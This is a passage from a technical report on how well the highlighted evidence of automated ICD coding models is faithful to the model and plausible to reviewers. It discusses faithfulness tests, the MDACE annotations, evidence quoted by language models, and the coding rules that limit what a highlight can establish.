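Sometimes no token reaches the threshold and the highlight is empty, which at least gives the reviewer a reason to be suspicious of the suggested code. With the standard model, highlights were empty for 21.1% of codes using attention and 3.0% using AttInGrad. The usual alternative, marking a fixed number of top-scoring tokens, always produces a highlight, even for suggestions that nothing in the note supports.

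The length of a highlight may also be informative. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) examined the same 50 trained models and found that they missed correct codes more often when the method extracted only a few words as evidence. This is more useful to a developer than to a reviewer, who doesn't see the codes that the model misses.

### Training on marked evidence

Developers can also train a model to put its attention where human coders found the evidence. They add a penalty to the training loss that grows as the attention weights move away from the marked words. If $E_{jn}$ spreads a total weight of one over the words marked for code $j$, a common form is

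$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(E_j \,\|\, A_j) = \sum_n E_{jn}\log\frac{E_{jn}}{A_{jn}}$$

The drawback is that annotations are expensive and people have to redo them for each code system. MDACE, the collection that Edin and colleagues used, has marked evidence for only 302 hospital admissions. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) had a language model, Gemini 2-Flash, mark the evidence instead. Training on its marks made the highlights match the evidence people had marked slightly better and left coding accuracy almost unchanged.

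If highlights match human evidence more closely, that does not mean the model uses that evidence. Edin and colleagues found that training on marked passages made attention highlights more convincing but gave no clear gain with gradient methods. If the model had learned to rely on better words, other methods should have shown a gain too. The researchers suspect that the training mostly makes attention better at producing highlights.

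Li and colleagues also tried a model that labels stretches of text directly with codes, so it cannot suggest a code without marking a passage. The marked passage is necessarily part of the prediction, although words outside it can still influence which code the model chooses. On the 50 most common codes, the model had lower precision than PLM-ICD (60.9% versus 67.6%) and lower macro F1 (53.5% versus 61.1%), but higher recall (76.3% versus 68.8%).

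### Quotations and reasons from language models

A language model can write its evidence before or after the code. If the code comes first, the evidence cannot have influenced it, and the model is finding support for a decision it has already made. Li and colleagues gave Gemini codes that hospital coders had assigned and asked it for evidence, so its quotations do not explain any coding model's decision. They may still help a reviewer find relevant passages.

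The model that Zhang and colleagues built writes the quotation first. With $x$ as the note, $E$ as the evidence and $C$ as the codes, the probability of the answer is

$$P(E,C\mid x) = P(E\mid x)\,P(C\mid x,E)$$

The quotation $E$ can influence the code $C$, but the model still has access to the whole note $x$. If the quotation has no effect on the code, $P(C\mid x,E)$ is the same as $P(C\mid x)$.

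Some indirect evidence suggests that the quotations help. When Zhang and colleagues trained on complete notes alone, writing the evidence before the codes raised micro F1 on the intensive care notes from 36.8% to 43.9%. But learning to write evidence could improve the model in general without each quotation determining the code beside it. For the outpatient notes in the training set, a language model looked for evidence when it already had the codes, so the coding model learned partly to imitate justification after the fact.

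The researchers describe MDACE as a benchmark for "evidence faithfulness", but they do not report a test of faithfulness as this report uses the word. They measured how much the quotations overlapped with evidence marked by humans and whether the quotations appeared in the note. They found that 98.9% appeared word for word. Most of the exceptions were small changes, such as "Astha" for "Asthma", or "ventricular fibrillation" where the note had "vfib". But a quotation can be accurate even if it had no effect on the code.

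A proper test would change the quotation while keeping the note the same, and check whether the code changes. Another would give the model only the quotation. Zhang and colleagues' model would suit the second test unusually well because the first stage of its training used short phrases to teach it codes.

Reasons in the model's own words are harder to check than quotations. Software can search the note for a quoted phrase, but it can't easily confirm a sentence such as "the treatment was directed at the pneumonia". A model could write that sentence just because coders usually write it in such cases.

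### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the note and watching the model's output. Sufficiency compares the output on the full note $x$ with the output on the highlight $r$ alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after they remove the highlight:

$$\mathrm{Suff} = f_j(x)-f_j(r), \qquad \mathrm{Comp} = f_j(x)-f_j(x\setminus r)$$

A good highlight has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score, which makes the names a little confusing. The model should perform well with little besides the highlight and badly without it.

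Here is a toy case. A model suggests J15.1 and highlights "pneumonia due to Pseudomonas", which any reviewer would find convincing.

| Input to the model | Probability of J15.1 |
|---|---|
| Full note | 0.90 |
| Note without the highlight | 0.85 |
| Highlight alone | 0.60 |

Removing the highlighted words lowers the model's score for the code from 0.90 to 0.85, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and the model would still suggest the code at any threshold up to 0.85. With only the highlighted words, the score is 0.60, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The highlight therefore explains little of the output, even though it is excellent evidence for the code.

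These numbers cannot show what the model did rely on. The note may repeat the diagnosis in another section, so the model could be reading the note correctly while the highlight marks only one of two relevant passages. Or the model may have learned that patients on a certain antibiotic usually get this code. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by removing every mention of the diagnosis and checking whether the model still assigns the code.

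### What the tests have found

Edin and colleagues trained each version of their model ten times with different random seeds and tested the highlights on 61 discharge summaries from MDACE. To measure comprehensiveness, they masked up to 100 tokens in order of importance. To measure sufficiency, they masked nearly everything, keeping at most the 100 most important tokens. The scores only make sense if the masking accumulates, though the printed formulas could be read as masking each token separately. Both scores are the average share of the original output that the model lost.

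| Method | Comprehensiveness, standard model | Sufficiency, standard model | Comprehensiveness, trained on evidence | Sufficiency, trained on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Attention rollout | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Attention | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Input times gradient | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
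| AttInGrad | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

All the methods except rollout do far better than random scores. AttInGrad has the best comprehensiveness, while the gradient methods have slightly better sufficiency. Masking AttInGrad's top tokens removed 86% of the output on average, so these scores clearly contain a lot of information about the model.

The right-hand columns suggest that training on marked evidence can make highlights both more convincing and less faithful. The sufficiency score for attention rose from 0.29 to 0.42 (higher is worse). However, the score varied widely between training runs, and comparisons between models are unreliable anyway. Edin and colleagues warn against comparing models on a closely related deletion measure. Comparing methods on the same model is safer.

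The test is also lenient, because a reviewer rarely sees 100 highlighted tokens for one code. Beckh and colleagues counted about two tokens per human evidence span in MDACE. A highlight that short could easily score like the toy case above, even if the method ranks the full set of tokens faithfully.

Li and colleagues tested the attention highlights of PLM-ICD and two older classifiers, CAML and LAAT, on the larger MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV collections. They measured Precision@N, the share of a model's top N codes that are correct, rather than the probability of a particular code. When they gave PLM-ICD only its 200 most-attended tokens, or 11–16% of the text, its precision fell by about 10% on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set. Removing the highlighted tokens reduced LAAT's precision the most. PLM-ICD lost less, and on MIMIC-III it also lost less than CAML. The researchers think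 PLM-ICD's pretraining lets it recover the same information from the rest of the note.

This result isn't directly comparable with the 0.82 in the table, though it looks worse for attention, because the two metrics measure different things. Suppose removing a highlight lowers a code's probability from 0.90 to 0.30. Edin and colleagues would count a loss of two thirds, but Precision@8 wouldn't change if the code stayed among the model's top eight. Precision@8 also depends on whether the codes are correct, so it is of little use for assessing highlights for wrong suggestions, where a reviewer most needs to avoid being misled.

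### The dispute over attention

Edin and colleagues place their findings alongside a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, *Attention is not Explanation*, which questioned whether attention weights from a model's final layer are faithful. A simple case shows why one might doubt it. Suppose a note mentions pneumonia twice and the model gives both mentions the same vector $\mathbf{h}$. Their contribution to the average is

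$$a_1\mathbf{h}+a_2\mathbf{h} = (a_1+a_2)\mathbf{h}$$

Swapping weights of 0.4 and 0.1 between the two mentions would change which one is highlighted but leave the output exactly the same. The right explanation therefore can't be determined from the output alone.

One can reasonably reply that the model did use one particular set of weights, and that another set giving the same output does not make the real one false. In this example, it also hardly matters to a reviewer which mention is highlighted. A more serious objection is that the model mixes information from different words, so a weight it really used may still point to the wrong word.

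In the coding results, attention had higher comprehensiveness than input times gradient, so the weights explain at least something about the model's predictions. But attention's comprehensiveness had a standard deviation of 0.08 across the ten training runs, against 0.01 for input times gradient, while the accuracy of the codes barely changed. Runs that put more of their top attention on punctuation and similar tokens had lower comprehensiveness, with a correlation of about −0.86. Edin and colleagues suspect that training doesn't control where the model stores information about the context, so the location differs between runs. A vendor who wants to use attention, or AttInGrad, which partly inherits the problem, should therefore test the exact copy of the model that customers will use, because another copy with the same F1 may have different comprehensiveness.

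### The objection that deletion tests use unnatural text

Deletion tests give a model text unlike its training data, so the output may drop because the text is strange, even if the deleted words were unimportant. Deletion can also change the meaning. If a system highlights only "pneumonia" in "no sign of pneumonia", the model may assign the pneumonia code a high probability from that word alone, and the highlight will score well on sufficiency even though it omits the negation. LIME and SHAP have the same weakness because they calculate their scores from altered notes.

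In the table, masking up to 100 random tokens reduced the model's output by only 3%, so a few gaps in a long note do little harm by themselves. It is therefore hard to attribute the 86% loss with AttInGrad to strange text. The objection applies much more strongly to sufficiency, because the model receives at most 100 real tokens from a note that may have had thousands.

One model that Edin and colleagues trained offers a partial check, because its training included notes with about 90% of the tokens masked. Its sufficiency score for AttInGrad was 0.18, compared with 0.22 for the standard model. But another model, trained without masked text and only to be less sensitive to small changes in its input, scored 0.17. Training on masked text therefore seems to make little difference to the score, although gaps this small could also be chance.

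### Who needs a faithful highlight

A reviewer who only has to check a code often does not need to know why the model suggested it. If the highlighted passage shows that the doctor diagnosed and treated pneumonia due to *Pseudomonas*, J15.1 is correct regardless of how the model arrived at it. Beckh and colleagues similarly assume that it is often enough to direct a coder to the right part of the note. The highlight helps the reviewer find the passage, and the reviewer judges whether it supports the code.

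The argument is weaker when the suggestion is wrong. Edin and colleagues warn that plausible but unfaithful highlights may lead coders to accept incorrect codes. Suppose the model suggests J15.1 (pneumonia due to Pseudomonas) only because the patient received a particular antibiotic. A faithful highlight would mark the drug, and the reviewer would probably notice that receiving it doesn't establish the diagnosis. A system designed to highlight the most convincing passage might instead mark "sputum grew Pseudomonas", which the reviewer could accept much more easily. Experiments with reviewers are needed to determine whether people catch more errors with faithful highlights.

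Edin and colleagues go too far when they argue that an explanation for a wrong code can look plausible only by ignoring how the model reached that code. A model that codes an old pneumonia as a current one may well have relied on the word "pneumonia" in the history section. A highlight on that word would then be faithful, and it would look plausible to a reviewer who hadn't read the section heading.

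Developers need faithful highlights much more than reviewers do, because they have to fix the model as well as the individual code. If the model assigns J15.1 because the note mentions an antibiotic, developers need to know this even when the code is right. A convincing highlight on the diagnosis would hide the problem until the hospital changed its prescribing and the model started making errors.

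Whether auditors need highlights that reflect the model's reasoning depends on what they are auditing. They can decide whether the record supports a single code by reading the record and ignoring the model. But if they want to know why a system keeps suggesting an expensive code, highlights that only show plausible evidence for each case will not help them.

A hospital that wants to know when a model will fail also needs faithful highlights, because highlights chosen to please coders would not warn it. The Taiwanese model lost accuracy at a second hospital where doctors recorded the relevant details in different sections of the summary. If faithful highlights at the first hospital had shown that the model relied mainly on the discharge diagnosis section, the buyer could have expected problems at the second before seeing any results.

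## How closely highlights match the evidence coders mark

Researchers need human judgment to measure how plausible a highlight is. They can ask experts to rate highlights, or have coders mark the evidence in a set of notes and count how often the highlights match it. Results from both methods suggest that highlights for correct codes often mark relevant text. But reviewers also see highlights for wrongly suggested codes, and researchers have hardly studied those highlights.

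### Expert ratings

In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018), Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues asked one physician to evaluate snippets for 100 codes that a model had predicted. For each code, he saw one snippet of about 14 words from each of four methods and picked those that adequately explained the code. He could also mark a snippet as highly informative.

| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
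|---|---|---|
| Attention (CAML) | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The similarity method does not use the model. It finds the phrase in the note that most resembles the code's description. It did about as well as attention, though it had a slight advantage because the researchers left out cases where no phrase resembled the description. A physician can therefore approve of a highlight that contains no information about how the model reached the code.

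Ratings like these are hard to repeat for every new system. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) used a classifier's ratings in place of a physician's. They trained a simple linear model to imitate a coding model's predictions and took explanations from the linear model. The classifier rated 65 of the linear model's 99 snippets favorably, compared with 48 for the original model's attention.

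Professional coders were much less impressed by a similar method a year later. In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) asked six professional coders and two people without coding experience to judge whether snippets were informative. They collected ratings of 3,813 snippets from each of two methods.

| Source of the snippet | Informative to lay raters | Informative to professional coders |
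|---|---|---|
| Attention | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| Linear models imitating the coding model | 57.3% | 9.4% |

The two imitation methods differed in their details, so the coders' verdict does not prove that the earlier classifier was wrong, but it does weaken the case for replacing expert raters with software. The lay raters were also far too lenient, presumably because they accepted snippets that only sounded related to the diagnosis. It is unclear whether the junior doctors who code in Scandinavia would judge more like the coders or the lay raters.

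### Marking enough evidence or all of it

*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) is the first public collection of clinical notes with the evidence marked for each code. Professional coders marked 9,499 evidence spans, mostly only a word or two long, in 302 admissions from the MIMIC-III database. Anyone can use the collection to score a new system without hiring more raters.

Two teams marked the evidence under different instructions. One coded all 302 admissions as hospital stays and marked enough evidence to justify each code. The other coded 52 of the same admissions for professional fees, which American doctors bill separately, and marked all the evidence it could find. The hospital team marked about 1.2 spans per code and the professional-fee team about 3.4.

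The researchers chose this arrangement as a compromise. Coders normally stop looking once they find adequate evidence, even if there is equally good evidence later in the record. Marking all the evidence is fairer to a system that highlights several passages, but it takes much longer.

Scores depend heavily on whether coders mark just enough evidence to support a code or all of it. If a note mentions hypertension four times, a coder marking just enough evidence would mark one mention, while a coder marking everything would mark all four.

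| What the system highlights | F1 if the coder marked one mention | F1 if the coder marked all four |
|---|---|---|
| The mention that the first coder marked | 100% | 40% |
| One of the other mentions | 0% | 40% |
| All four mentions | 40% | 100% |

Tuning a system on the first kind of marks will make it highlight less. The system must also predict which mention the coder picked, and no simple rule determines that. Beckh and colleagues expected the hospital team to have marked evidence nearer the start of each document, since people read from the top, but found no such pattern.

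To reduce the problem, Cheng and colleagues also calculated scores that ignore position, so that a highlighted word counts as correct if the coder marked the same word anywhere in the note. For an attention model trained on marked evidence, this raised precision from 37.4% to 69.4% on the hospital team's notes, but only from 32.6% to 41.0% on the professional-fee notes. The larger gain would be expected if many apparent mistakes on the hospital notes were repeats of the marked evidence. But the looser score can be too generous. For example, a highlighted "hr" meaning "hour" would count as correct if the coder had marked "hr" meaning "heart rate" elsewhere in the note.

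Even marks meant to cover all the evidence are approximate. Beckh and colleagues compared the marks for 331 codes that both teams had assigned to the same notes. The hospital team's evidence was a subset of the professional-fee team's for only 55 of them. The comparison was strict, so small differences in where a span begins or ends may explain part of the result. Cheng and colleagues say their coders may have missed some evidence in the longest records.

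Before the main work, the two coders in each team independently marked the same three charts. Cheng and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.53 for the hospital team and 0.24 for the professional-fee team, where one coder lacked experience. The coders had often marked similar evidence in different places, or disagreed about whether to record optional codes for symptoms and external causes.

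After the coders discussed their differences, alpha rose to 0.97 and 0.96. This shows that colleagues can reach a consensus, but another pair might have reached a different one. A skilled coder's highlights would probably score well below 100% against MDACE, so a system shouldn't be expected to reach 100% either. Some marks are also incomplete. One coder marked only "effusions", although the researchers considered "bilateral pleural effusions" the correct evidence. A system that highlighted the whole phrase would have lost points for the better answer.

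### How close the highlights come

Beckh and colleagues tested highlights on MDACE's 61 test documents, which have 586 evidence spans from the hospital team. They used AttInGrad, which multiplies attention by a gradient score. They tested two models that Edin and colleagues had released, one trained on marked evidence and one trained without it, using the copy of each with the best highlights.

F1 gives little information about how far a highlight is from the right place, so the researchers sorted the results into five categories. In the made-up examples below, the coder marked "aspiration pneumonia" under the discharge diagnosis.

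| Category | Definition | Example of a highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same tokens as the coder marked | "aspiration pneumonia" under the discharge diagnosis |
| Proximate | At least one token from every marked passage, with any mismatched tokens within a window of ten | only "pneumonia" under the discharge diagnosis |
| Partial | Some overlap, but the highlight misses a marked passage or includes words farther away | "pneumonia" there and again in another section |
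| No match | No shared tokens | "aspiration pneumonia", but only in another section |
| Empty | No token reaches the threshold | nothing |

The model trained on marked evidence highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases, counting exact, proximate and partial matches together. Exact matches were much rarer. The evidence-trained model had more of them than the other model, and the two shared only 49. It also had fewer empty or non-matching highlights, though the two models' highlights fell into the same category 74% of the time.

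Highlights that don't match the coder's often mark good evidence elsewhere in the text. Two of the researchers, who have basic medical knowledge, compared each non-matching highlight with the wording the coder had marked. They judged 46% of these highlights equivalent for the evidence-trained model and 53% for the other. Very few highlights were empty, so counting the equivalent ones as matches would raise the evidence-trained model's match rate to nearly 90%.

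That estimate is probably too high for practical purposes. The researchers compared words without their context, so "pneumonia" in "no sign of pneumonia" would have counted as equivalent to "pneumonia" in a diagnosis. One correct token is also a lenient standard. Cheng and colleagues checked 50 highlights from their own model and found that the model exactly matched 30 of 33 single-word spans but only 3 of 17 longer ones. For example, it highlighted "peptic" instead of "peptic ulcer disease". A reviewer would still find the right line but couldn't judge the code from the highlight alone.

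Newer language models show a similar drop when the test becomes stricter. Zhang and colleagues built a model that quotes its evidence before writing a code. On MDACE, the model's quote shared at least one token with the coders' passage in 74.5% of cases. This fell to 54.2% when the shared tokens had to make up more than half of all the tokens in the two passages combined.

The model's confidence does not help much in identifying the best highlights. In the evidence-trained model that Beckh and colleagues tested, codes whose highlights exactly matched the coder's evidence had an average probability of 61%, compared with 69% for partial matches and 47% for non-matches. Models missed more codes when they highlighted few words, but the length of the coder's evidence made little difference, so short evidence does not seem to make a code harder to predict. A weak prediction may produce low word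 scores, so that few words reach the threshold for highlighting.

### Whether a drug counts as evidence

The models sometimes highlighted a drug as well as the disease, such as "ACE" (ACE inhibitors lower blood pressure) with "hypertension" and "acyclovir" (an antiviral drug) with "shingles". Both highlights look reasonable, but doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition.

Beckh and colleagues argue that a drug the patient took before admission may indicate a disease but should not be the main explanation for the disease's code. They say the drug explains nothing if the doctor prescribed it after making the diagnosis. They found similar cases with related illnesses, such as "anxiety" being used as evidence for a depression code. They conclude that feature attribution does not reveal causal relations.

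This conclusion confuses whether a highlight is faithful to the model with whether it is good evidence for the code. The word "acyclovir" may well have raised the model's probability for shingles, which would make the highlight faithful, but that doesn't make the drug a good reason to record the code. The match categories don't show whether an extra drug name is good evidence either, because they count it as a proximate match if it is near the marked disease and a partial match if it is farther away.

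Other annotators have defined evidence differently. Li and colleagues had medical professionals mark 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and count medications and indirect mentions as evidence. A highlight on "acyclovir" could therefore be scored as correct against their annotations but wrong against those in MDACE. Their passages are also longer, averaging 5.4 tokens, more than twice the length of those in MDACE.

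On this new collection, the attention highlights of coding classifiers scored very badly. The scores below count matching tokens anywhere in the note.

| Source of the highlight | F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2-Flash | 37.3% |
| LLaMA-3.3 | 35.0% |
| PLM-ICD attention, top 200 tokens | 8.8% |
| LAAT attention, top 200 tokens | 7.2% |
| CAML attention, top 200 tokens | 6.5% |
| Terms linked to codes in an existing dataset | 6.1% |

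Li and colleagues conclude that the classifiers' highlights do not align with human explanations, but the 200-token setting makes the highlights look worse than they are. The annotators marked about 13 tokens per code on average, so a 200-token highlight that contained all 13 would have a precision of 6.5% and an F1 of only about 12%. In a separate test on the 50 most common codes, which used the top 50 tokens, PLM-ICD still scored 12.0% while Gemini scored 31.4%. Gemini's advantage is therefore real, but probably smaller than in the table.

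Gemini also had an easier task, because it received the recorded codes one at a time, while the classifiers had to predict the codes. A fair comparison would also include codes that do not apply, to check whether Gemini returns no evidence for them.

Some of the remaining difference between Gemini and the annotators seems to reflect the annotators' marking habits. When the researchers added five annotated examples for the main hypertension code to the prompt, Gemini's F1 for that code rose from 32.2% to 66.4%. Presumably Gemini could already recognize hypertension, and the examples mainly showed it how much text these annotators marked. Shing and colleagues saw the same kind of effect with coding itself. A low overlap score can therefore mean that a system highlights irrelevant text, or only that it marks relevant text differently from the annotators.

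### Highlights for wrong suggestions

All the overlap scores above compare a model's highlights with evidence marked by coders, who mark evidence only for codes they think are correct. If a model suggests pneumonia for a patient who never had it, MDACE has no evidence span for pneumonia in that note. Beckh and colleagues therefore left wrong suggestions out of their evaluation. They acknowledge this and recommend that researchers at least report how many wrong suggestions they exclude.

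The evaluation also includes highlights that no reviewer would see, because it covers every code in the reference standard, whether or not the model suggested it. With a threshold of 0.5, the evidence-trained model would have suggested the correct code in 374 of the 586 cases. In the other 212 (36%), the researchers scored a highlight for a code the model would not have suggested. Including these cases is reasonable for comparing highlighting methods, but it does not reflect what happens during a review.

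| Type of code | Does the reviewer see a highlight? | Does the overlap score include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and suggested | Yes | Yes |
| Correct but not suggested | No | Yes |
| Wrong but suggested | Yes | No |

Suppose a system suggests ten codes, seven of them correct, and its highlights overlap with the coder's evidence for six of those seven. Its overlap score, which covers only the correct suggestions, is 86%. If the highlights for the three wrong codes were obviously irrelevant, a reviewer would probably reject those codes quickly. The score would be the same if those highlights were convincing phrases from the patient's history, which are far more likely to cause commission errors.

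Training a system to produce more plausible highlights could therefore help reviewers when its codes are correct but mislead them when the codes are wrong. Current scores would measure only the benefit.

On MDACE, only 57.3% of the codes suggested by Zhang and colleagues' model matched the reference standard. The researchers also used a language model, GPT-5.1, to compare the meaning of the model's quotations with the coders' evidence. Their published recall and F1 imply that about 70% of the quotations matched. However, this comparison pooled all the evidence in a note without checking which code each quotation supported, so a matching quotation could count as a success even if the model had attached it to the wrong code.

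Some suggestions outside the reference standard are defensible, which makes the missing evaluation harder. In one outpatient note that Zhang and colleagues examined, a woman had sprained her wrist by hitting a pole while playing tennis. The reference standard listed only the sprain. The model also suggested codes for striking an object and for playing a racquet sport, and quoted the relevant words for each. The researchers argue that the coding guidelines support both extra codes. Experts would therefore have to separate the real errors from the defensible codes before judging how convincing the highlights for those errors are.

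Older ratings may already contain some of this information. Mullenbach et al. and Kim et al. both sampled codes that a model had predicted, and many of those predictions were probably wrong, given the models of that period. Neither team reported separate results for correct and incorrect codes. Raters in the 2022 study saw each snippet with the code and its description but not the full note, so they could have called a snippet informative without knowing that the code was wrong for the patient. Splitting those 3,813 ratings by whether the hospital had recorded the code would be an easy first step, though hospital records are an imperfect standard.

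For now, a high overlap score suggests that the system often points to a relevant place in the note when a code is correct, which could well save a reviewer some searching. The score doesn't show that reviewers make better decisions, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare people working with and without their system. A reviewer who skips most of the note because of a highlight may miss the reason to reject a wrong code.

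## What highlighted text can and cannot establish about a code

A highlight shows that certain words appear in the record. To accept a code, a reviewer must also decide whether those words describe the patient's current condition and whether the coding rules allow the code. Much of the information for these decisions lies outside the highlighted words, and some of it isn't in the note at all.

### The claims behind a code

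Anyone who calls a code right is making several claims at once.

| Claim | Can a highlight settle it? | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The record mentions the condition | Yes | Knowledge of synonyms and abbreviations |
| This patient has it now | Sometimes, if it covers the whole sentence | The section heading and later notes |
| The code meets the coding rules | No, but it helps | The rules, the care setting and the author of the words |
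| The code is specific enough | No, but it helps | Any further detail elsewhere in the record |
| The codes are in the right order | No, and it helps only a little | The reason for admission and the competing diagnoses |
| The diagnosis is clinically sound | No, though marked test results may help | The other findings and clinical judgment |
| No other code is missing | No, it has no bearing on this | The whole record |

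American coders follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), which the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services and the National Center for Health Statistics updated on October 1, 2026. Under these rules, two similar pairs of highlights can differ in whether they justify a code. If a system highlights "pneumonia" in one place and "mechanical ventilation" in another, this does not justify the code for ventilator-associated pneumonia, because the doctor must have documented that the ventilator and the pneumonia are connected. But if the system highlights "hypertension" and "chronic kidney disease", the coder should normally presume a connection and use the code for hypertensive kidney disease, even if no sentence connects the two, unless the doctor clearly rules it out.

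Whether highlighted text can support a code also depends on who wrote it. A coder may take a patient's body mass index from a dietitian's note, or the stage of a pressure ulcer from a nurse's. But the diagnosis of obesity or of the ulcer itself must come from the physician or other practitioner legally accountable for it. A highlight on "BMI 41" therefore can't justify an obesity code on its own.

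Specificity is harder to check because the same word often fits both the right code and a wrong one. A highlight on "pneumonia" is equally good evidence for unspecified pneumonia and for the first half of "pneumonia due to *Pseudomonas*". The unspecified code is correct if nobody has established the type, which the reviewer can confirm only by checking the rest of the record for an organism. Gan and colleagues found that PLM-ICD's Jaccard score on MIMIC-IV was 51.2% when only the first three characters of a code had to match and 42.1% when the whole code did.

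Ordering the codes requires comparing the patient's conditions, and the rules for doing so differ between countries. In American hospitals, the main diagnosis is the condition found, after study, to be chiefly responsible for the admission. Norwegian doctors instead choose the condition that the treatment was mainly for. If a patient is admitted with pneumonia, then falls and needs major hip surgery, the two rules could produce different main diagnoses from the same highlights.

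A code can be correct even when the diagnosis is mistaken, because CMS and NCHS treat the doctor's statement that a patient has a condition as sufficient for assigning the code, whatever clinical criteria the doctor used. When parts of the record conflict, the coder should ask the doctor.

### A worked note

Here is an invented discharge summary for a hospital inpatient:

> A 71-year-old woman came in with fever and cough. CT showed no pulmonary embolism. She was treated for breast cancer in 2009 and has had no recurrence. Her mother had type 2 diabetes. The patient takes metformin. She had hyponatremia on arrival, which was corrected by restricting fluids. The discharge diagnosis was probable pneumonia, treated with antibiotics.

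Suppose a model makes four suggestions and misses one code.

| Suggestion | Highlight | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| J18.9, pneumonia | "pneumonia" | Accept it |
| I26.99, pulmonary embolism | "pulmonary embolism" | Reject it |
| C50.919, breast cancer | "Breast cancer" | Reject it, or replace it with Z85.3, a history of breast cancer |
| E11.9, type 2 diabetes | "type 2 diabetes" and "metformin" | Ask the doctor |
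| None | None | Add E87.1, hyponatremia |

Every highlighted word is in the note, so software that checks quotations would find no errors, but only one of the four suggestions is ready to record.

The pulmonary embolism is the simplest error. The system marked the name of the disease and left out the "no" in front of it.

The patient had breast cancer but no longer has it. Coders can record a past illness with a history code, though the guidelines are not entirely consistent about when. One passage accepts history codes on any record, while the passage on additional hospital diagnoses allows them if the past illness affects current care. Two competent coders could therefore disagree about whether to add Z85.3, the history code for breast cancer, but neither should record current cancer.

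The diabetes suggestion is the most persuasive of the wrong ones because its two pieces of evidence seem to support each other. The first describes the patient's mother, and the second is a drug that doctors also prescribe for other conditions, such as polycystic ovary syndrome. The patient may well have diabetes, but the note doesn't say so, and the doctor can quickly answer whether they do. Coders vary in how willing they are to infer a diagnosis from drugs and test results. This was the main difference Shing and colleagues could find between the habits of the two teams that had coded the same outpatient notes.

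The model missed hyponatremia, a low level of sodium in the blood. It should be coded because the doctor named and treated it. If the note had given only a low sodium value, the coder could not have added the code without asking the doctor, because an abnormal test result is not a diagnosis until the doctor says what it means.

Longer highlights would make several of these errors easier to see. If the whole sentence were marked, the reviewer would read "CT showed no pulmonary embolism" and "Mother had type 2 diabetes". But the usual overlap scores penalize extra words, which gives developers a reason to keep highlights short. Longer highlights would still not reveal the missing hyponatremia code.

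### The same words at discharge and in a clinic

The reviewer can accept J18.9 even though the doctor wrote only "probable pneumonia". CMS and NCHS tell hospital coders to code a diagnosis as if it were established when the doctor describes it at discharge as probable, suspected, likely or something similar. Their reason is that the tests, follow-up and first treatment for a suspected condition are much the same as for a confirmed one.

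The rule for outpatients is the opposite. Coders must not record a diagnosis the doctor calls probable, and should instead code whatever is certain, such as the symptoms.

| Where "probable pneumonia" appears | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Hospital discharge summary, for the hospital's bill | Pneumonia (J18.9) |
| Outpatient visit | Fever (R50.9) and cough (R05.9) |
| Hospital admission note, when doctors later ruled pneumonia out | No pneumonia code |

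The inpatient rule covers the hospital's bill but not the doctor's separate bill for professional services, according to RACmonitor's trade press article *Don’t be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*. The same sentence about a patient can therefore justify a pneumonia code on the hospital's bill but not on the doctor's.

Some diseases are exceptions even in hospital. Coders may record HIV and specific strains of influenza only if they are confirmed. The doctor's plain statement that the patient has the disease counts as confirmation, even without a positive test. If the doctor writes "probable avian influenza", the coder uses a code for influenza from an unidentified virus.

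The outpatient rule can be more permissive for X-ray reports. If the physician who interprets an outpatient's X-ray reports definite pneumonia, the coder can use that diagnosis, whereas for an inpatient the treating doctor must also indicate that the finding matters.

The highlighted words could be identical in all these cases. The highlight could also be perfectly faithful to the model and match what a human coder would mark, so neither of these usual tests would distinguish the right code from the wrong one. Shing and colleagues describe coding a "probable" diagnosis as a habit that approaches the limits of compliance. This is fair for the outpatient notes that make up most of their data, but the rules generally require coding such a diagnosis on a hospital's inpatient bill.

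A model trained on hospital discharge summaries has probably learned to code "probable pneumonia" as pneumonia, which is an error in an outpatient clinic. Developers could prevent many of these errors with a simple rule based on whether the patient was admitted, which the software usually has on record. Without such a rule, the reviewer has to remember that the two settings differ.

### Contrary evidence and missing codes

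Highlights are meant to show why a model suggested a code, so a reason to reject the code may well stay unmarked. The contrary evidence was right beside the highlighted words in the worked note, but in a full hospital record it may be in another document. For example, an admission note might mention pneumonia, while a note from the third day attributes the same symptoms to heart failure. A reviewer who reads only the highlighted passage in the admission note would see what looks like a clear diagnosis of pneumonia and miss the later note.

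Text outside the highlight can make a code wrong without contradicting the highlighted words. For example, a system might suggest I10, the code for ordinary high blood pressure, and highlight "hypertension" in the discharge diagnosis. If another section mentions chronic kidney disease, the presumed connection between the two conditions usually makes I10 the wrong code. This is one reason CMS and NCHS tell coders to review the entire record.

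A weak highlight doesn't prove that a code is wrong. The doctor of the woman who takes metformin may have written "type 2 diabetes" in the admission note. In that case, a reviewer who rejects the code because the highlight is weak makes an under-reliance error. A reviewer who wants to be sure has to search the record anyway.

The system highlights text only for codes it suggests, so a missing code has no highlight, and even the best Taiwanese model often missed codes. Developers could mark every condition that the note mentions, whether or not the model suggests a code for it. That would have drawn attention to the hyponatremia, but it would also have marked the embolism and the mother's diabetes. Conditions that the software failed to recognize would still be unmarked.

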